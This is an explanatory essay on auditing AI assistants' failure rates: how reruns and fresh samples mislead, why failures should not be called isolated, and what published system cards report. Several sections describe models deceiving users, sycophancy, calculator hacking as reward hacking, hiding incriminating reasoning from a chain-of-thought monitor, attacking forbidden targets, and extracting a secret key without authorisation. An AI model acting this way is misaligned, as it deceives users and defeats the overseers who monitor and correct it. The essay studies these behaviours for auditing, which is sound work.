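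Rerunning only the prompts that failed can make an unchanged model look improved. If each of a red team's 500 prompts has a 12% chance of causing a failure, about 60 will fail the first time. Rerunning only those 60 would produce about 7 failures, which looks like an improvement of almost 90%, but rerunning all 500 would again produce about 60. The developer should therefore rerun the whole set.

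A rerun is more informative when the developer measured how often the prompt failed before the repair. If it failed in all 20 attempts before and in none of 20 afterwards, the repair has clearly changed the response to that prompt. But it may have changed little else. For example, adding the failed prompt and a correct answer to the training data might teach the model only that answer.

To check whether a repair fixed the underlying problem, the auditor could write 25 versions of the prompt before the repair, give the developer 12 and keep the other 13. If the repaired assistant passes the 12 but still fails on many of the 13, the developer has fixed only particular wordings. If the developer then sees the 13 and repairs the assistant again, the auditor needs new ones. For much the same reason, Schwarzer and Niekum recommended checking models with measures that were not used in training.

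Success on the hidden versions would be good evidence that the repair works for similar requests, but it would not show whether the repair has caused failures elsewhere. Suppose the developer stops the assistant from promising refunds by making it more cautious. The assistant may now refuse refunds that customers are entitled to, and none of the 25 prompts would test for that. A repair that involves more training on a few examples is also narrow training, and the insecure-code experiments show that such training can affect a model's behavior on unrelated subjects.

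#### Why the auditor needs a new sample

The original 400 conversations came from the old assistant. The repaired version may still have failures that the sample missed, and it may have new ones.

A new random sample covers both. The table shows what would happen if the auditor sampled 400 conversations with the repaired assistant and again accepted at most 3 failures.

| Effect of the repair | New failure rate | Expected failures in the new sample | Chance of passing |
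|---|---|---|---|
| Removes three quarters of all failures | 0.25% | 1 | 98% |
| Removes one quarter | 0.75% | 3 | 65% |
| Changes nothing | 1% | 4 | 43% |
| Doubles the failure rate | 2% | 8 | 4% |

A repair that works well will probably pass a second audit on a new sample. But a useless repair also has a 43% chance of appearing to work, because a sample of 400 is rather small for an assistant with a 1% failure rate. Passing the second audit shows that the new failure rate is probably acceptable. To show that the repair lowered the rate, the auditor would have to test the old and new versions on the same large random sample of inputs.

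Each repair and retest gives a faulty assistant another chance to pass by luck. An assistant with a 2% failure rate has about a 4% chance of passing each audit. If the developer makes five repairs that don't work and the auditor draws a fresh sample after each, the chance of passing at least once is about one in five. The auditor can limit this risk by deciding in advance how many attempts to allow and making each test stricter. To keep the total risk below 5% over five attempts with samples of 400, the auditor could pass the assistant only if a sample contains at most one failure.

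The auditor could draw half of the new sample from conversations about refunds, to check the repaired area more closely, and half from all other conversations, to look for possible side effects. The auditor would then weight the results by each group's share of traffic.

### A logged fault and a learned habit

The case for treating a failure as isolated is strongest when an external fault caused it and complete logs show which conversations were affected. Suppose that for two hours in March, a deployment mistake made the assistant use last year's refund policy. The logs record the policy version for every conversation, and 1,200 conversations used the old one. One of the 4 failures the auditor found is among them. The auditor replays that conversation 300 times with the current policy, and the assistant never fails.

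The auditor reads all 1,200 affected conversations and finds 300 failures. The other 3 failures in the sample project to about 7,500 in the rest of the month, for an estimated total of about 7,800. The upper bound is about 19,700 failures (19,400 for the rest of the month plus the 300 known failures), or 1.97% of all conversations, just below the tolerable rate of 2%. If the auditor had found 600 failures among the affected conversations, the upper bound would have been just above the tolerable rate.

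The boundary in this case comes from the software's records, which existed before anyone had seen the failures, so the developer could not have moved it to include an inconvenient conversation. The auditor can also check whether any other deployment in March used the wrong policy. For both reasons, the claim of isolation is far better supported than one based on a feature the failures happen to share.

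Some risk remains because the auditor investigated this fault only after it appeared in the sample. Separating out external faults only when the assistant would otherwise fail the audit raises the chance of an incorrect approval, as treating Portuguese separately did. The audit plan should therefore state in advance which kinds of logged fault the auditor will examine in full. The final total should include failures from those faults, even if the developer has since corrected them.

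Suppose instead that the assistant promised the refund because it has learned to give in to insistent customers. The developer has confirmed the pattern on separate data and repaired the model, which now passes 300 consecutive reruns of the failed conversation. This is good engineering, and it is better evidence that a failure is isolated than most developers could offer.

But the logs have no field for insistence, and any grader that looked for it would make mistakes. The pattern shows that insistent customers are more likely to receive a wrong promise, but other customers may receive some too. The same habit may also have led the assistant to skip an identity check or accept a false complaint, and a search for refund promises would not find those failures. The repair also doesn't change what the assistant did in March.

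The auditor therefore cannot examine every affected conversation and lacks evidence strong enough to show that the rest of the month was free of the problem. The failure remains in March's projection, where it represents 2,500 conversations. If the repair worked, the developer can show it with a random sample from the first month customers used the new version.

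## Deployed systems: measured rates, published audits and failures called isolated

OpenAI publishes some failure rates from real ChatGPT conversations in its system cards, the safety reports it releases with new models. These measurements resemble the assistant's audit fairly closely because they start from a sample of what users actually asked. The cards also describe several failures that OpenAI traced to a particular cause, so we can try the anomaly test on real cases.

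### How often ChatGPT deceives its users

A reasoning model writes out a chain of thought before it answers. OpenAI calls a reply deceptive if it misrepresents that reasoning or the model's actions, for instance by describing a search the model never ran. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI used an AI monitor to read the chains of thought from a large set of conversations representative of real use. The monitor flagged as deceptive about 4.8% of replies from an older model, o3, and about 2.1% of those from a near-final version of GPT-5's reasoning model.

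OpenAI does not report the number of conversations or a confidence interval for these figures. In a large sample, though, the monitor's mistakes matter more than chance. OpenAI tested the monitor on an internal set of deceptive and honest conversations, and estimated that it caught 84% of the deceptive ones and that 81% of its flags were correct. If both figures held for ordinary traffic, the missed deceptions and false flags would nearly cancel, and GPT-5's true rate would be about 2.0%.

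The monitor's 81% precision may well not hold in ordinary traffic, because it depends on how many of the test conversations were deceptive, and nearly all replies in ordinary traffic are honest. If the monitor wrongly flags 1% of honest replies, the usual correction for grader error gives true deception rates of about 1.3% for GPT-5 and 4.6% for o3. If it wrongly flags none, GPT-5's rate would be 2.5%. GPT-5 looks better than o3 in both cases, provided the monitor works equally well on both models, but its actual rate is uncertain by a factor of about two.

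The total also counts minor and serious deception together. In one category GPT-5 did worse than o3 because it more often left out sources that its instructions required, though in many of these cases there was no relevant source to cite. An auditor would have to decide before the test whether to count a missing citation as a failure when no relevant source exists.

OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (December 2025) gave a deception rate of 1.6% for GPT-5.2. AI monitors again graded large samples from A/B tests that gave some users the model before its release. The rate for GPT-5.1 was 7.7%. Projecting GPT-5's 2.1% to GPT-5.1 would have underestimated the rate by a factor of almost four, unless changes in the monitoring explain part of the gap.

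Williams and colleagues later measured eight similar kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.2's traffic after release. The eight rates add up to 0.95%, so at most 0.95% of replies showed any of these kinds, compared with 1.6% in the system card. The categories, period and users all differed, so both figures may be right. But the system card's figure is at least 1.7 times as high, which is probably far more than chance would produce in samples this large.

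#### Errors per claim and per reply

The unit of measurement matters just as much for factual errors. For the GPT-5 card, an AI grader with web access checked replies to prompts representative of ChatGPT use. In OpenAI's chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, 4.5% of the factual claims by GPT-5's reasoning model were wrong, and 4.8% of its replies contained at least one major error. The two percentages are similar only by coincidence. Replies contained between seven and eight claims on average, so if errors occurred independently, about 29% of replies would contain at least one error of any size.

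People who checked the grader's work agreed with it on 75% of claims. If those claims were typical, people and the grader disagreed several times as often as the grader found an error. OpenAI examined the disagreements and concluded that the grader tended to catch errors that people had missed. That may be right, but the error rate still depends heavily on whether people or the grader judge the claims.

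### Difficult prompts and real traffic

Assistants A and B had identical red-team results but very different failure rates. Real data show a similar pattern. Williams and colleagues published GPT-5.4's failure rates on OpenAI's difficult prompts and in a uniform sample of about 700,000 ChatGPT conversations from March 12 to 26, 2026. An AI grader labelled the final reply in each sampled conversation.

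| Disallowed content | Failure rate on difficult prompts | Failures per 100,000 replies in real use | Rate on difficult prompts divided by rate in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | 16.9% | 13.7 | 1,230 |
| Harassment | 21.0% | 63.4 | 330 |
| Hate | 5.7% | 39.0 | 150 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 110.2 | 61 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.0% | 11.4 | 0 |
| Extremism | 0.0% | 4.6 | 0 |

No single factor converts the failure rate on difficult prompts into the rate in real use. The difficult-prompt rate for harassment is 330 times the real rate, but dividing the rate for sexual content by 330 would predict 20 failures per 100,000 replies instead of the actual 110. The ranking also differs, with harassment the most common failure on difficult prompts and sexual content the most common in real use. GPT-5.4 passed every difficult prompt on extremism and non-violent wrongdoing but still failed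 in both categories with real users.

The study reports standard errors, which most of the system cards' traffic figures lack. With 700,000 conversations, the 95% confidence interval for harassment runs from about 58 to 69 failures per 100,000 replies. That interval accounts only for sampling error. The researchers also found that the rate of a typical kind of misbehaviour varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next. OpenAI changes the models' instructions during a deployment, which may explain some of the weekly variation. A rate measured over two weeks in March could therefore be quite inaccurate by May, even for the same model.

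Clerical mistakes can matter more than either. Williams and colleagues' preregistered forecasting plan listed GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 replies. The correct figure was 267.7, and they reported the error themselves.

#### Looking for failures nobody has listed

All of these rates are for kinds of misbehaviour the researchers already knew about. Williams and colleagues also ran an automated search for new kinds in GPT-5.4's traffic and found none, from which they derived an upper bound of about 1 reply in 35,000 for any new kind.

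At that rate, 700,000 conversations would contain 20 cases on average, and the chance of fewer than 10 would be 0.5%. The researchers allowed for up to ten undiscovered kinds, which raises the total risk of missing one to 5%. The bound also depends on the search noticing every kind with at least 10 cases in the sample. The main evidence that it does is a single success, in which it found calculator hacking (calculations passed off as web searches) in a simulated release of GPT-5.1. Calculator hacking is fairly common, so the search may do less well on something rarer or better hidden.

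### The 2026 system cards

OpenAI's more recent system cards contain forecasts made with the replay method that Williams and colleagues tested. For the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026), the company replayed conversations representative of GPT-5.4's traffic and graded GPT-5.5's replies automatically. It estimated that about 0.056% of replies would potentially violate its harassment policy. On the difficult prompts for the same policy, GPT-5.5 failed 17.8% of the time, about 300 times the estimated rate.

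The text gives no uncertainty interval for the 0.056%, and OpenAI warns that its estimates are sometimes significantly biased. It found this when it had GPT-5.4 rewrite replies in GPT-5.4's own conversations, and the failure rates did not match those in the real traffic. The forecast also leaves out the filters and other safeguards around the model, so OpenAI expects the real rate to be lower.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) gives the most detailed count. OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks that its employees had given its coding agent, once with GPT-6 Astra and once with the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Another AI model simulated the responses of the agent's tools. A monitor then rated each result for severity. Level 3 means misbehaviour that a reasonable user would probably not anticipate and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking.

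| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks flagged at level 3 or above | 73 | 34 |
| Share of tasks | 0.135% | 0.063% |
| Approximate 95% confidence interval | 0.106–0.169% | 0.043–0.088% |

The card gives counts without intervals, so the intervals in the table are calculated from the counts. OpenAI reports a 53% reduction. If the two counts are independent, the data are compatible with a reduction of about 30% to 69%, so Astra's improvement is very unlikely to be due to chance.

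The monitor may catch a smaller share of Astra's misbehaviour than of Sol's, because it judges partly from the chain of thought, and OpenAI found Astra less likely to write incriminating things there. Suppose it caught 90% of Sol's serious misbehaviour but only 60% of Astra's. The true counts would then be about 81 for Sol and 57 for Astra, a reduction of 30% instead of 53%. OpenAI's evidence of evasion comes largely from tests in which it told the model to evade the monitor, so the real difference in detection rates may be smaller than in this example.

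Astra also showed signs of suspecting a test in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. When OpenAI excluded the tasks in which either model expressed this suspicion, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This is somewhat reassuring, but a model can suspect a test without writing that down.

#### How well the monitor works

For the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI tested an earlier version of this kind of monitor on 21 real transcripts that it had labelled as level 3. OpenAI ran the monitor ten times on each transcript, and it flagged level 3 in 97.6% of the runs. With only 21 transcripts, even a perfect result would put the 95% lower bound on the share it catches at about 87%.

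The test may also be circular. OpenAI's reviewers mostly read transcripts that the monitor has already placed at level 3 or 4. If the 21 came from those transcripts, the test mainly shows that the monitor's ratings are consistent with its earlier ones.

OpenAI tested how the monitor would handle an unfamiliar kind of misbehaviour by removing the description of each known kind from the monitor's instructions, one at a time. The monitor still rated 95% of the serious cases at level 2 or above, but it rated fewer than half at level 3. A new kind of serious failure could therefore occur twice as often as it is flagged at level 3, and reviewers who read only level 3 flags would miss most cases.

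The population is also limited to OpenAI employees' coding tasks that used at least one tool and whose files OpenAI could reconstruct. OpenAI advises against reading the result as a direct measure of safety for outside customers.

### Audits by outsiders

In all of these cases the developer chose the sample, ran the grader and decided what to publish. Outsiders usually can't sample a company's logs, so Williams and colleagues tried a public substitute, 100,000 conversations drawn at random from WildChat, which dates from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts of misbehaviour rates from WildChat were wrong by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private traffic. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more often 64% of the time. An outsider could use this method to check a developer's figure for gross errors, but it is much too imprecise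 to distinguish a 1% failure rate from a 2% one.

European law gives some outsiders more access. Under the Digital Services Act, independent auditors must examine the largest online platforms and search engines at least once a year. They assess compliance with all the Act's obligations and should give a clear opinion, according to EU Reporter's *Commission adopts rules on independent audits under the Digital Services Act*. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2023) contains the detailed rules. Article 3 concerns the scope of the audit and the "reasonable level of assurance", a phrase financial auditors use for high but not absolute confidence.

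An audit opinion can be clear without showing how the auditor treated the errors. For example, the Act requires platforms to give users reasons when they remove a post. Suppose an auditor samples 60 removals and finds 2 without reasons. As in the PCAOB's example with the same numbers, that is too many to conclude that the true rate is below 5%. If the auditor instead lists the two as exceptions, confirms that the platform has since sent the missing reasons and gives a favourable opinion, the auditor has left both errors out of the projection. A reader can detect this only if the audit report gives the sample size, the method of selection, the number of exceptions and the tolerable rate.

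The same auditors have to assess how platforms manage systemic risks, including the spread of illegal content and harm to elections. They can sample content and have lawyers judge it, but a simple random sample may contain no illegal posts. If 1 post in 10,000 is illegal, a random sample of 400 has a 4% chance of including one. Auditors would find more if they sampled likely violations more heavily, with known probabilities, as Pinterest does.

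The auditor also has to choose between counting posts and counting views. Suppose 100 posts in a million are illegal and each gets 1,000 times as many views as an ordinary post. The illegal posts make up 0.01% of posts but about 9% of views. If the risk is the spread of illegal content, views seem the better unit.

### Failures with an explanation

OpenAI did not ask for an anomaly exception in any of the following cases, and it often qualified its explanations carefully. But a developer under pressure could still present any of them as isolated, so we should ask what evidence there is that the rest of the traffic was unaffected.

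#### The flattering update to GPT-4o

In May 2025, OpenAI explained how it had responded to sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement) in GPT-4o. It had withdrawn a newly deployed version of the model and changed the instructions of the version that stayed in use. The GPT-5 system card describes these events but does not give the share of conversations that the withdrawn version handled.

A log of model versions would identify every conversation the withdrawn version answered, but the sycophancy has no such clear boundary. OpenAI also adjusted the remaining version, which suggests that it saw a problem there too. Early A/B tests of GPT-5's main model later gave more direct evidence. In a random sample of replies, sycophancy was 69% less common with GPT-5 than with the most recent GPT-4o among free users, and 75% less common among paying users. GPT-4o was therefore still sycophantic three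 to four times as often as its successor after OpenAI had withdrawn the bad update.

An auditor could examine the withdrawn version separately, but would have to keep sampling the others for the same behaviour. OpenAI reports only the relative reductions, so readers can't tell whether sycophancy fell from 4% of replies to 1% or from 0.04% to 0.01%.

#### Questions about missing images

To test whether its models admit that they can't see something, OpenAI asks them questions about charts and removes the charts. GPT-5.2 tried to answer 88.8% of the time, compared with 34.3% for GPT-5.1. OpenAI found that some prompts had strict requirements, such as outputting only an integer, so the model couldn't say that the image was missing without violating them.

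OpenAI then ran the test with lenient requirements, which is the right way to check such an explanation.

| Output requirements | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 34.3% | 88.8% | 54.5 points |
| Lenient | 34.1% | 54.0% | 19.9 points |

OpenAI attributed the increase partly to the strict requirements, and its figures support this. More than a third of the increase remains when the requirements are removed. The requirements made no difference to GPT-5.1, so the change must lie in how the newer model handles conflicts between instructions and honesty. That could affect other conversations in which an instruction leaves no room for an honest answer.

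These percentages are not failure rates in ordinary use, since few users ask about a chart without attaching it. GPT-5.2 also gave deceptive results more often than GPT-5.1 on coding tasks designed to be impossible (25.6% compared with 17.6%), but its deception rate in real traffic was far lower.

#### Failures blamed on the test

GPT-5.5 failed 13.2% of OpenAI's difficult prompts about hate, compared with 5.7% for GPT-5.4. In a note under the results, OpenAI attributes the score to requests to translate hateful text, which its policies allow. If this is right, the grader applied the wrong criterion, those replies were not failures, and the auditor should not project a failure rate from them.

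However, the correction has to apply to every model. If the grader also penalised GPT-5.4 for translations, that model's score should improve too. OpenAI left the poor score in the table with an asterisk, which is better than deleting it, but did not publish a corrected score for any model.

Rechecking only the failures is also risky, because it can lower the count but never raise it, even if every correction is right. Suppose the assistant's grader counted 4 failures in the 400 conversations, but one was a false alarm and it missed one failure among the other 396. An auditor who rechecks only the 4 will report 3 failures, while one who rechecks all 400 will still report 4.

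OpenAI was more cautious about another GPT-5.5 result. Its forecast showed an increase in fabricated facts, but it suspected that the software that removes personal details from conversations was causing false alarms, and said this needed further investigation. An auditor could test the explanation by having people grade the same replies with the original conversations available. Until someone does, the higher figure should stand.

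#### Calculator hacking

Williams and colleagues describe calculator hacking as a form of reward hacking, in which a model exploits the way its training scores it. The behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1. It affected 11.0 replies per 100,000 in GPT-5.2 and 35.2 per 100,000 in GPT-5.4.

This case shows that evidence of a successful repair can be misleading. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 per 100,000. Based on that forecast, a developer who had not yet looked at real traffic could have announced that the problem had shrunk by about 85%, when it had tripled. Replaying more conversations would not have revealed the error, because it came mainly from the test environment.

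Calculator hacking is easy to define and involves one tool, so an auditor could list every conversation in which the model used the browser and examine those separately. But that would address only this form of the behaviour. Anyone who treated calculator hacking as an isolated quirk would have missed a similar, more common failure that the same study found. GPT-5.4 misstated what its tools had returned, or invented results, in about 207 of every 100,000 replies, up from 65 with GPT-5.2.

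#### The Hugging Face incident

The GPT-6 Astra card also describes OpenAI's response to a recent incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Earlier OpenAI models had misbehaved while working on very difficult problems from ExploitGym, a benchmark in which models try to break into software. OpenAI tightened its controls on training and testing, and built a new test around the same kind of problem, with a second, forbidden target near the one the model was supposed to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the forbidden target in 55.4% of attempts at the highest reasoning setting, and Astra in none.

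In a different test, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found failures that a developer might have thought it had fixed. The test used simulated cybersecurity tasks that happened to leave internet access switched on. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra acted outside the scope of its task in 60 of 499 runs (12%), sometimes by trying to slip malicious code into other people's software. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it still acted outside that scope in 2 of 500 runs.

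The runs were simulations, and Astra often considered in its reasoning that they might be, so the Institute is unsure how far the result applies to real situations. The scenario was also designed to elicit the behaviour, so 12% is not a rate for ordinary use. The runs do show that the absence of failures on OpenAI's test was specific to that test. Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI added to it that observing no failures does not establish reliability in other settings.

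The replayed coding tasks are further evidence that the behaviour also occurs outside difficult security problems. In one of the tasks flagged at level 3, an employee asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications. Astra extracted a secret key from a running service and used it to read messages, with no sign in the conversation that anyone had authorised this.

### Why counting incidents doesn't give a failure rate

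Incident reports cover only the faults that someone noticed, investigated and decided to publish. Suppose two companies each have ten serious faults in a year. One detects eight and publishes all of them, while the other detects two and publishes one. The more careful company will appear to have eight times as many faults. Even a complete list wouldn't give a failure rate unless the companies also published how many conversations they handled and how many each fault affected.

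Sudden faults are easier to notice than steady ones. In the example of the outdated refund policy, a two-hour deployment mistake caused 300 failures, and a company might well write a report about it. The assistant's other failures, about 7,500 a month, might never be reported as an incident because nothing changed. A customer harmed by one of these is no better off than one harmed by the deployment mistake, but only a random sample would reveal them.

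Companies probably also find it easier to publish a failure once they know its cause. If so, specific causes will be more common among published incidents than among failures in general. A developer who wants to call one of the assistant's 4 failures isolated could cite many reports in which engineers found a single faulty component, but these would be poor evidence about a failure drawn at random. To learn how often failures have a narrow cause, researchers would have to investigate every failure in a random sample and count those that nobody could explain.
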